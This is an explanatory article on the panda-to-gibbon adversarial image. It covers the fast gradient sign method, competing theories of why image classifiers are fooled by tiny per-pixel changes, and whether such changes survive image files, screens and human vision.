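# The panda-to-gibbon image: why people cannot see what the network sees in tiny per-pixel changes

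## The panda that a network called a gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The most famous one is a photograph of a giant panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, first posted in December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) changed the photograph's colour values by an amount too small to notice. An image-recognition network that had labelled the original "panda" labelled the altered copy "gibbon" (a small, long-armed ape) with 99.3% confidence. A person who compares the two copies sees the same panda in both.

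### The three panels

The figure is laid out as a sum. The first term is the panda photograph, which GoogLeNet, a leading image-recognition network of that year, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The second term is the number .007 followed by a square of coloured speckle that looks like television static. GoogLeNet labels the speckle alone "nematode", a kind of roundworm, with 8.2% confidence. The result is the altered photograph, which GoogLeNet wrongly labels "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

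The middle panel is easy to misread because Goodfellow and colleagues printed the speckle at full strength. The .007 in front of it means that the altered photograph on the right contains the speckle at seven thousandths of that strength, too faint for readers to see. According to the middle panel's label, the network did not recognise the speckle as a gibbon at full strength without a panda underneath, which suggests that the speckle is not a disguised picture of a gibbon.

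### From a photograph to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level. GoogLeNet takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, according to *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), so it receives the panda as 150,528 numbers. Software first converts the whole numbers into real numbers on a different scale, and the .007 is measured on that scale.

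A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. GoogLeNet's labels come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1000 categories. GoogLeNet divides 100% among these labels and returns the one with the largest share. That share is the "confidence" in the figure, and it need not match the chance that the label is right.

The list also has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier divides 100% among its labels for any image it receives. An even split would give each label 0.1%. "Nematode" at 8.2% is far above that, though the other labels still share more than nine tenths of the total. Noise can be labeled with higher confidence. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for a data-science website, Goodfellow mentions a network that classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses, with high confidence.

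To find the speckle, the attacker needs a gradient. During training, a program measures the network's error on a labelled image as a single number and calculates how that number would change if each of the network's internal weights moved slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how the error would change if each of the image's 150,528 pixel values increased slightly. Together, these results are the gradient with respect to the image. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe earlier attacks as using training gradients, which normally update the network, to update the input instead. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a picture of an aeroplane. The attacker tests which direction in "picture space"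 makes "cat" more probable, and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

The speckle in the panda figure shows only the sign of the gradient, plus or minus, for each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues named their procedure the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In one step, it moves every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the network's error.

Epsilon (ε) is the most that any one pixel value may change, and an attacker can change every value by that much at once. How large a given ε is depends on the scale of the pixel values. For the panda, ε is .007 in GoogLeNet's own input units, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one grey level. In the same paper, they set ε to .25 for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 64 grey levels out of 255, a change that anyone would notice, although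 people can still read the digits easily.

The FGSM, as Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it, raises the error on the correct label without specifying which wrong label replaces it, so nobody chose "gibbon" in advance. Attacks of this kind are called untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) gives an example against SqueezeNet, another ImageNet classifier, using demonstration code whose target was changed from "great white shark" to "cabbage butterfly". The network classified the altered photograph of a golden retriever as a cabbage butterfly, though the photograph looked unchanged to the eye.

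If perturbations contain any features of the class they lead to, a person is more likely to find them in a targeted attack, where the procedure selects every change because it favours a chosen label. In an untargeted attack, the adversarial label, which is the wrong label the network ends up giving, may just be the category that happened to lie closest.

### What Szegedy and colleagues had found

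A year before the panda image, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images with imperceptible changes that altered a network's answer. Given an image *x* and a chosen wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r*, measured over the whole image, that would make the network give *x* + *r* the label *l* while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is generally too hard to compute, so they approximated one with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine.

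The method worked on every image the researchers tried, in all the networks they studied. For AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, they printed a set of randomly chosen photographs that the network had labelled correctly. After the change, it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels. The researchers magnified the difference between the two versions tenfold so that readers could see it.

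*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* compares the two methods and reports that the changes from L-BFGS are concentrated on the object in the picture, while those from the sign method spread over the whole image. The panda image was made with the sign method, so its speckle covers the background as much as the animal, and there is no particular spot for a viewer to check.

A comparison in the 2013 paper shows that the harm depends on the direction of the change, meaning which pixels go up and which go down together, and that networks are not upset by just any disturbance. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, computed for the network under attack, reduced its accuracy to zero.

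Szegedy and colleagues also discovered that a perturbation made to fool one network can fool another, an effect called transfer. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations computed against one network fooled that network every time. A network of a different size trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of the altered digits, and a network of the original design trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of similar strength led to error rates between 2% and 3%, hardly higher than on clean digits. When they amplified the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the error rates of those two networks rose to 98% and 43%, while error rates with noise of the same size stayed below 3%.

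So a perturbation is largely, but not wholly, specific to the network it was made on, and the part shared with other networks grows as the perturbation gets stronger. This helps attackers who have no access to a model's gradient. OpenAI explains that they can train a substitute to imitate the model's answers, compute adversarial examples on the substitute, and try them on the original.

### Attacks that people can see

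The change to the panda image is a per-pixel perturbation, which alters nearly every pixel by a small amount. Other attacks make plainly visible changes, and results about one kind of attack do not automatically hold for another.

A fooling image is made without a starting photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm that randomly varied a population of images, kept whichever AlexNet scored highest for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes, and repeated this for thousands of generations. Some runs produced static, and others produced regular patterns of stripes and shapes. AlexNet's median confidence in the patterned images was 88.11% across the classes, about the same as for natural photographs. People would not name the objects unprompted, but once told the label they can often see a reason for it. The "baseball"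 image, for example, has red stitching on a white background.

Other attacks change only a small share of a photograph's pixels, but change those pixels a lot. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes this as the reverse of the usual approach, because the number of changed pixels is limited but the size of each change is not. Papernot and colleagues altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, and the network classified the images as the digit they wanted in 97% of cases. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) altered a single pixel per image. This changed the label of 68.36% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 16.04% of those from ImageNet.

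Patches and stickers placed on or near physical objects can fool classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), a classifier labels a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labels the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed sticker is placed next to the banana. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) tested black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier identified it as a wrong sign chosen in advance in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses one or two plain black or white stickers in the same position on every traffic sign.

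| Kind of attack | Where the change sits | Limit on its strength | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel perturbation | Nearly every pixel | ε for each pixel value, often a few grey levels or less | The original picture |
| Fooling image | The whole image, with no original underneath | None | Static or an abstract pattern |
| A few heavily changed pixels | One pixel to a few per cent of them | None | The original with stray dots or speckles |
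| Patch or sticker | One or more small areas | None | The original scene with something stuck on it |

### Why no gibbon?

People can make more sense of the visible attacks than the inventors of those attacks supposed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given to such images, and the guesses were more accurate than chance. But the two psychologists wrote of the panda that they "doubt humans could see a gibbon in this image, even under forced-choice conditions".

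In a forced-choice experiment, the participant must pick one of the answers offered. If the choices are "gibbon" and one unrelated label, blind guessing is right half the time. A score reliably above half shows that the participant picked up some information from the image, even if they have no impression of an ape and feel sure they guessed. The doubt therefore covers faint hunches as well as recognition, but Zhou and Firestone did not test it. They left the panda out of their experiments for reasons that included the limits of human eyesight and the ease with which a small rotation undoes such attacks.

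People might respond to a perturbed picture in three ways that are easily confused, and an experiment on one does not settle the others. They might notice that the picture has changed without knowing how the network now labels it, as happens with heavy noise. They might be able to pick the network's label when asked. The perturbation might also sway their own judgement of what the picture shows, which can happen without their noticing the change or guessing about networks.

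Goodfellow offered an argument that would settle the last of them without an experiment. Adversarial examples transfer between models that do the same task. If human brains made the same kind of mistake, images that fool the models would also be optical illusions for people, and people are evidently not confused by them. This is good evidence against a strong shared illusion but weaker evidence against a slight one, because the amount of transfer varies even between networks. In the digit experiment, examples transferred between two networks of identical design caused 5.9% errors. A person simply looking at the panda image would not notice an effect of that size in human vision.

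That leaves four explanations for the missing gibbon.

- The change is below what eyes or screens can show. Goodfellow's post describes the panda's perturbation as too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication, in which case readers of the figure never had anything to see.
- The change carries real information about the class, of a kind that people do not use. Photographs of gibbons may share faint regularities that help to predict the label but that a very small change can reverse (researchers call these non-robust features), and nothing in ordinary training stops a network from relying on them.
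- The change carries no picture of a gibbon and only exploits the network's arithmetic. A great many tiny shifts, each harmless alone, would then add up inside the network to a large change in its output, and a person who searched the speckle for a gibbon would be searching for something that is not there.
- People do register the signal, but very weakly. It would then never amount to an impression of a gibbon, and would show only as a slight tilt in people's choices over many trials or in recordings of brain activity.

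These explanations can all be true at once. The change to the published panda may be too small for any screen to show, while a stronger perturbation made by the same method shifts people's guesses. The second and third explanations conflict the most, but a single perturbation could contain a little real information about the class and a lot that works only on one particular network.

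## Theory: how many tiny changes add up to a wrong answer

The panda image first appeared as an illustration of Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that they arise because deep networks are so irregular. Goodfellow's theory became known as the linear explanation, and its core is a short sum.

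### Adding up the pixels

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input number by its own weight and adds up the products. If *x* is the list of pixel values and *w* is the list of weights, the total is the score *w*·*x*. Suppose a positive score means "gibbon" and a negative score means "panda".

An attacker adds a perturbation *η* to the image, and the score becomes

*w*·(*x* + *η*) = *w*·*x* + *w*·*η*

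The photograph's contribution, *w*·*x*, does not change, so the attacker only has to make the added term *w*·*η* large without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Each pixel value adds its change times its weight to this term, so the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε where the weight is positive and lower it by the full ε where the weight is negative. In symbols, *η* = ε·sign(*w*). (The paper omits the ε, but it is needed for the next step.) No contribution then cancels another, so with *n* pixel values and weights of average size *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*.

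The limit ε applies to each pixel value regardless of image size, while ε*mn* grows with every pixel value added. A GoogLeNet input has *n* = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. If ε is 0.007 in the network's own input units, as in the panda example, and every weight has an illustrative size of 0.01, a single pixel value can shift the score by only 0.00007, but all of them together can shift it by about 10.5.

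The effect of a shift in the score depends on how the classifier turns scores into probabilities. In logistic regression, the standard method for two classes, a score of −5.25 corresponds to a 0.5% probability of "gibbon" and a score of +5.25 to 99.5%. A shift of 10.5 can therefore take the classifier from near-certainty that the image shows a panda to near-certainty that it shows a gibbon.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average and typically has a size of about ε*m*√*n*, which here is 0.03. That would move a probability of 50% to less than 51%. The attacker's changes produce a sum √*n* times as large as this typical size, or about 388 times for an image of this size and less for smaller images.

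| Image | Pixel values (*n*) | Shift with chosen signs (ε*mn*) | Typical shift with random signs (ε*m*√*n*) | Ratio (√*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 55 |
| GoogLeNet input | 150,528 | 10.5 | 0.03 | 388 |

This explains the difference Szegedy and colleagues found between random noise and computed perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, which means hiding a message inside a picture. A linear classifier responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

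"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" points out that an 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than one grey level, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that at every pixel. But a weighted sum includes every change, however small.

### From one score to a deep network

A deep network computes many weighted sums in layers and applies a simple non-linear function between layers. The most common one, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, and a network built from ReLUs likewise computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers prefer such functions because they make training easier, and suspected that the same straightness leaves networks open to attack.

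To apply the argument to a deep network, they replaced the network near a given image with the flat function that touches it there. Write *J* for the network's error on an image *x* with the true label *y*, and ∇*J* for the gradient of that error with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation,

*J*(*x* + *η*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + *η*·∇*J*

The last term has the same form as *w*·*η*, with the gradient in place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation:

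*η* = ε·sign(∇*J*)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It finds the most damaging perturbation within the per-pixel limit for logistic regression, but only estimates it for a deep network. The estimate is as accurate as the linear approximation of the loss that the method relies on.

Even this crude estimate produced high error rates. With ε set to .25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the changes made a simple linear classifier misread 99.9% of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each pass on the largest of several weighted sums, misread 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. The team took these results as support for the theory, because a method based on a straight-line approximation should not work well on functions that are far from straight lines.

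In one experiment, training on chosen signs protected a network much better than training on random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a maxout network on a mixture of clean digits and FGSM examples, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel left that error rate at 86.2%. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the network learned little from it about resisting the attack.

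The formula also shows how an untargeted attack can end at "gibbon". For a classifier like GoogLeNet, the gradient of the error works out as

∇*J* = (sum over all labels *c* of *p*<sub>*c*</sub>∇*z*<sub>*c*</sub>) − ∇*z*<sub>panda</sub>

Here *z*<sub>*c*</sub> is the network's score for label *c*, and *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of probability the network already gives that label. The step pushes the panda score down and pushes every other score up in proportion to its present share. GoogLeNet's 57.7% for "panda" left 42.3% for the other 999 labels. If "gibbon" held much of that remainder, the speckle included a push towards "gibbon", mixed with pushes towards other labels. Taking the sign then made every pixel change the same size. "Gibbon" had the highest score after the step, though the calculation used no picture of a gibbon.

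### Threes and sevens

In a deep network, the perturbation depends on the image, and its parts are hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also tried the method on a logistic regression that only had to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

This model is small enough to inspect completely. It has one weight for each pixel, learned only from images of 3s and 7s. The signs of those weights form the optimal perturbation for every digit, which is added to push the answer one way and subtracted to push it the other. Yet according to the paper, a person looking at this pattern would not readily recognise that it had anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

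At this ε the change is easy to see, and the paper also prints the pattern on its own in black and white, so faintness cannot be the reason. If the judgement is right, a perturbation can be plainly visible and consist entirely of what a classifier has learned about two shapes, yet look like neither of them.

The sign operation may be part of the reason people see no shape in the perturbation. A pixel at the edge of the image, where the classifier has learned almost nothing, may have a tiny but nonzero weight. The sign method still changes that pixel by the full ε, as much as it changes a pixel in the middle of a stroke. The perturbation therefore shows the sign of each weight but not its size, and a person would need both to make out a shape.

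### Why other networks make the same mistake

The linear explanation also offers an account of transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues pushed a handwritten 4 further and further along the FGSM direction and traced a network's ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers held over long stretches. A perturbation therefore needs only to point broadly the right way and be strong enough, and many perturbations meet both conditions for more than one network. If adversarial examples instead sat in tiny isolated pockets, a perturbation made for one network would fool another only by luck.

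That does not explain why two networks so often give the same wrong label. The team hypothesized that trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier learns similar weights whichever part of the data it is trained on. They tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and running the ones it misclassified through two shallow models, a linear classifier and an RBF network. The units of an RBF network respond only to inputs close to a stored point, so it behaves very differently from a weighted sum.

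The linear classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label in 54.6% of cases, and the RBF network did so in 16.0%. Among the examples that both models in a pair got wrong, agreement rose to 84.6% for the linear classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. The 84.6% is how often the linear classifier makes the same mistake as the maxout network once the perturbation has fooled it, not how often perturbations transfer. Together, the two percentages for each model imply that the linear classifier misclassified roughly 65% of the examples and the RBF network roughly 30%.

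The hypothesis predicts the gap between the two models. But the RBF network still agreed more than half the time, which is too often for a model chosen to be unlike a linear one. The team explained this by saying that the RBF network has a strong linear component, since it also agreed with the linear classifier in 53.6% of their shared errors. They did not claim to have explained every mistake that carries over from one model to another.

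RBF networks also differ in their confidence when they are wrong. A shallow one misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits at ε = .25, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. A weighted sum grows more extreme the further an input moves in a favoured direction, whereas an RBF unit's output falls towards zero as the input moves away from the unit's centre. The linear explanation would lead us to expect high confidence in wrong answers, such as the 99.3% for the panda image.

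### How straight are the networks?

In its strict form, the explanation assumes that a network is flat all the way from the original image to the altered one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, using an algorithm they devised to find every point where the straight line between two images crosses a crease in the network. If the assumption held, an image and its FGSM copy would lie on the same flat piece, and the line between them would cross no creases.

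The lines crossed many creases, and more over the same distance than lines in random directions did. For normally trained networks in one set of tests, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.99 to 1.76. So the network's response tends to be less straight along the direction of attack than along a random one, though in at least a quarter of cases it was not.

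A function with many creases can still be nearly flat if the creases are shallow, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image, the only one that FGSM uses, with the gradients on the pieces along the way. The average error was above 250%. The flat approximation therefore describes the networks they examined poorly, even over the short distance of an attack, and the strict form of the linear explanation is wrong for them.

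Many small effects can add up even if the network is not strictly linear. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, not the sizes, and the signs need to be right only somewhat more often than wrong. If 55% of the signs in the worked example push the score in the intended direction and 45% push against it, the shift is a tenth of 10.5, or about 1.05, which is still some 39 times the typical effect of random signs. A gradient can be far off in size and still be a useful guide to direction, which would explain why the method works as often as it does.

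The diagnosis that networks are "too linear" holds up less well. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer creases along the same lines, so the resistant networks were straighter. The formula ε*mn* is consistent with this, because a perfectly straight function can still be safe if its slope, *m*, is small. But linearity alone does not explain why ordinary training produces steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to people.

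### A boundary that lies too close

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) had already disputed another part of the argument. They observed that the added term *w*·*η* grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score *w*·*x*, so the ratio between the two stays the same. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Making each classifier misread 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

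The objection holds for enlarged copies of the same picture, where each new pixel repeats what its neighbours already show. It is weaker when different pixels' contributions to the original score largely cancel, because that score then grows more slowly with *n* than the attacker's sum does. Still, the objection shows that a large *n* alone does not produce adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier that had 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples. They used artificial images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. When they moved a black image in the direction that changed the classifier's answer, its right half turned grey at the decision boundary and white beyond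 it. Anyone could see that the image now belonged to the other class.

In their view, this classifier differs from GoogLeNet in where the boundary between the classes runs. Natural photographs take up a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, most of which look like static. We can picture the photographs as a thin sheet in that much larger space. Training tests a classifier only on the sheet, so the boundary has to cut the sheet in the right places but may meet it at almost any angle. If the boundary tilts until it is nearly parallel to the sheet, a small change is enough to move any photograph to the wrong side.

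Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear classifiers. Their reference point is the classifier that compares an image with the average member of each class. An attack on it moves the image in the direction from one average to the other, so the image comes to look like the other class. They measured the strength of another classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its weights and those of the reference classifier, and showed that this angle can become very large with almost no loss of accuracy. In one of their calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the direction of less variation changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. In their experiments, such tilting appeared when training fitted the data too closely, and stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced it.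 *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a related explanation for deep networks. They argue that early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the sheet of natural images and stays there. The rest of training makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes if the network's confidence changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. The quickest way to change a photograph's label is then to move it a very short distance straight off the sheet.

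In the model, a perturbation looks like static because the attack runs at right angles to the sheet, whereas a move towards gibbon photographs would run along it. In a space with *n* dimensions, a typical direction at right angles to a given one is spread over all the coordinates, with each entry around 1/√*n* of the total length. For a GoogLeNet input, that is about 1/388 of the total length per pixel value, positive or negative with no visible order.

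To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. They made perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps instead of one and stays within the permitted limit. Then they split each perturbation into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they print, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the sheet was much smaller and hardly affected the network, but people could make sense of it once it was amplified. When the label changed from 8 to 2, this part darkened the strokes that close the two loops of the 8. When it changed from aeroplane to ship, this part made the ground blue like the sea.

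The researchers report that for ImageNet photographs, this readable part is too weak to change how the picture looks, because so many pixels would have to change. In one attack that changed the network's answer from white shark to goldfish, the readable part was a small orange cluster. If that holds generally, a perturbation contains a faint sketch of its target, but the sketch has almost no effect on the network's answer. The evidence consists of selected pictures and relies on an approximation of the sheet, and the researchers judged for themselves what the patterns resembled. They also left transfer as an open problem, but suggested that networks trained on similar images all stay close to a sheet of the same shape.

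### Features that share directions

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that by using directions at other angles, but each feature then slightly activates those it overlaps with. This arrangement, called superposition, works well as long as few features are active at once, which is normally the case for natural images.

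Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit the overlaps between features. To activate a target feature, an attacker slightly changes many features that overlap with it. Each change also activates the target a little, and these effects add up. This is the same sum *w*·*η*, with features in place of pixels, and an attacker can repeat it at each layer. On this account, a perturbation looks like noise because the features it changes are unrelated except that they share the same space.

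Their best evidence comes from toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and try to restore them. In these models they could control the amount of superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, apart from a dip where features sat in opposite pairs. Training the toy models to resist attack also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real ImageNet classifier, they could not control superposition, so they relied on indirect signs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into separate features, and counted the active ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average, and examples made with PGD, a multi-step attack, activated 351. Examples made with FGSM, the one-step attack used on the panda, activated 128, so the account fits PGD much better than FGSM.

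Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived which perturbation should work best for a given set of overlaps. They used an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could calculate the right answer after any perturbation without asking a person. The perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When they gave the network enough room to store every class at right angles to the rest, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example, because the network's answer changed only when the correct answer did.

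The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks, which the dimpled manifold model does not explain. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs rose and fell together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Networks trained on similar photographs may make the same mistakes because their features come to overlap in similar ways.

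Stevinson and colleagues also found signs of this in image classifiers. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the network had to represent the ten classes with two numbers, but only 0.16 when it could use ten. The two-number network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but need not be the cause in every network. In their account, which they present as a refinement of the linear explanation, linearity makes the attack possible and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

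*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work with the faint regularities known as non-robust features. Elimadi trained toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The models trained to resist attack discarded exactly the 70 weak features every time, even in settings where an ordinary model kept all 100. This result follows partly from the setup, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and he had defined the weak ones as non-robust. It still shows that the two accounts are compatible, since a network can learn real but faint regularities and also store them in a way that lets an attacker activate them together.

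### The viewer missing from the equations

None of these theories models the person looking at the picture. The linear explanation comes closest with its limit ε, but ε measures only how far pixel values move. Tanay and Griffin point out that changing one corner pixel by ε counts as much by this measure as changing every pixel by ε, though the two changes do not look equally large. Shamir and colleagues describe a perturbation as mostly perpendicular to the sheet of natural images, but whether a viewer could learn anything from the small part that runs along the sheet depends on the viewer's eyesight and knowledge of gibbons.

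Even the example of the 3s and 7s remains in dispute. Tanay and Griffin thought they could interpret the weights that Goodfellow's team had printed. To them, the pattern looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, quite unlike the fine-grained speckle in the panda figure. Both teams were reporting what their own members saw in the same model's weights. Showing the pattern to people who do not know its source, and asking them which two digits it separates, might settle the dispute, but further analysis of the weights would not.

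## Measurement: whether the change reaches the screen and the eye

People can see a gibbon in the altered panda only if the alteration reaches their eyes. The image file has to store it, the screen has to show it, and the viewer's sight has to be sharp enough to detect it. The file for the published panda may not even have stored the alteration.

### Can a file hold the change?

Goodfellow and colleagues equate the panda's ε of .007 with one grey level. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, including Goodfellow, put the change at less than 1/255 of the range of pixel values and conclude that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot save it. Zhou and Firestone also say that such perturbations are often too small to alter a displayed pixel. These statements do not quite agree, because a file can store a change of exactly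 one grey level. Who is right depends on the scale of GoogLeNet's input and on how the software that saves the picture handles fractional pixel values.

If GoogLeNet's input runs from −1 to 1, the 255 steps of an 8-bit image cover a range of 2, so one grey level is about 0.0078 and .007 is about 0.89 of a grey level. The attack moves a pixel value of 120 to 120.89 or 119.11. Software that rounds to the nearest whole number saves 121 or 119, so the change survives and is slightly larger than the one the network received. Software that drops the fraction saves 120 or 119, so every upward change disappears and every downward change grows to a full grey level. This leaves the same speckle at half strength, on a picture that is half a grey level darker overall.

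On other scales the answer is different:

| Scale of the network's input | One grey level | .007 in grey levels | Saved change if software rounds | Saved change if software drops fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.89 | +1 or −1 | 0 or −1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 1.79 | +2 or −2 | +1 or −2 |
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 or −1 |

The caption of the panda figure mentions GoogLeNet's "conversion to real numbers" but does not give the scale. The two descriptions of the change narrow it down. On a scale from 0 to 1, .007 would be nearly two grey levels, which a PNG file could easily store. On a scale from −1 to 1, it is 0.35% of the range, just under the 0.39% that one grey level takes up, so Elsayed and colleagues are right about the size and Goodfellow and colleagues are right to the nearest level. The team may also have used a full grey level, 0.0078, and truncated the number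 to three decimals. Either way, "cannot be saved" is too strong, because a file can store 0.89 of a grey level rounded up to 1.

These limits don't apply to the network, because a program can pass it the altered pixel values directly, fractions included, without saving an image. A reader sees the panda only after software has saved it and probably resized it for the page. Anyone who looks for the gibbon in a published copy may therefore be studying different pixel values from the ones GoogLeNet received.

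Storage cannot be the whole explanation, though, because networks also fail on changes large enough to be saved in an image file. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained networks to tell 200 species of birds apart and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary ResNet50 network identified 73.72% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 0.15% when the attacks could change each pixel value by up to one grey level. The accuracy of a second network, DenseNet121, fell from 76.88% to 0.05%.

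Many researchers now use larger changes and save them without loss. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) published 216,000 altered images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They limited the changes to 8, 16 or 32 grey levels and saved the images as lossless PNG files. With changes this large, the main obstacle is the limited range of pixel values, since a value already at 255 cannot go up. Elsayed and colleagues, who changed values by 32 or 40 grey levels, first rescaled their photographs to the range from 40 to 215 so that every value could move up or down.

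### How much contrast the eye needs

Whether a viewer can see a stored change depends first on its contrast. For a pattern of light and dark stripes, contrast is the difference between the lightest and darkest parts divided by their sum:

contrast = (*L*<sub>max</sub> − *L*<sub>min</sub>) / (*L*<sub>max</sub> + *L*<sub>min</sub>)

*L* here is the light that leaves the screen. On a typical display, it is roughly proportional to the pixel's value in the file raised to the power of 2.2, an exponent called the display's gamma.

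If neighbouring pixels in a plain mid-grey area with a value of 128 alternate between 127 and 129, the brighter pixels give off (129/127)<sup>2.2</sup>, or about 1.035, times as much light as the darker ones, a contrast of about 1.7%. Shifts of 4 grey levels up and down give a contrast of about 7%, 8 levels about 14%, and 16 levels about 27%.

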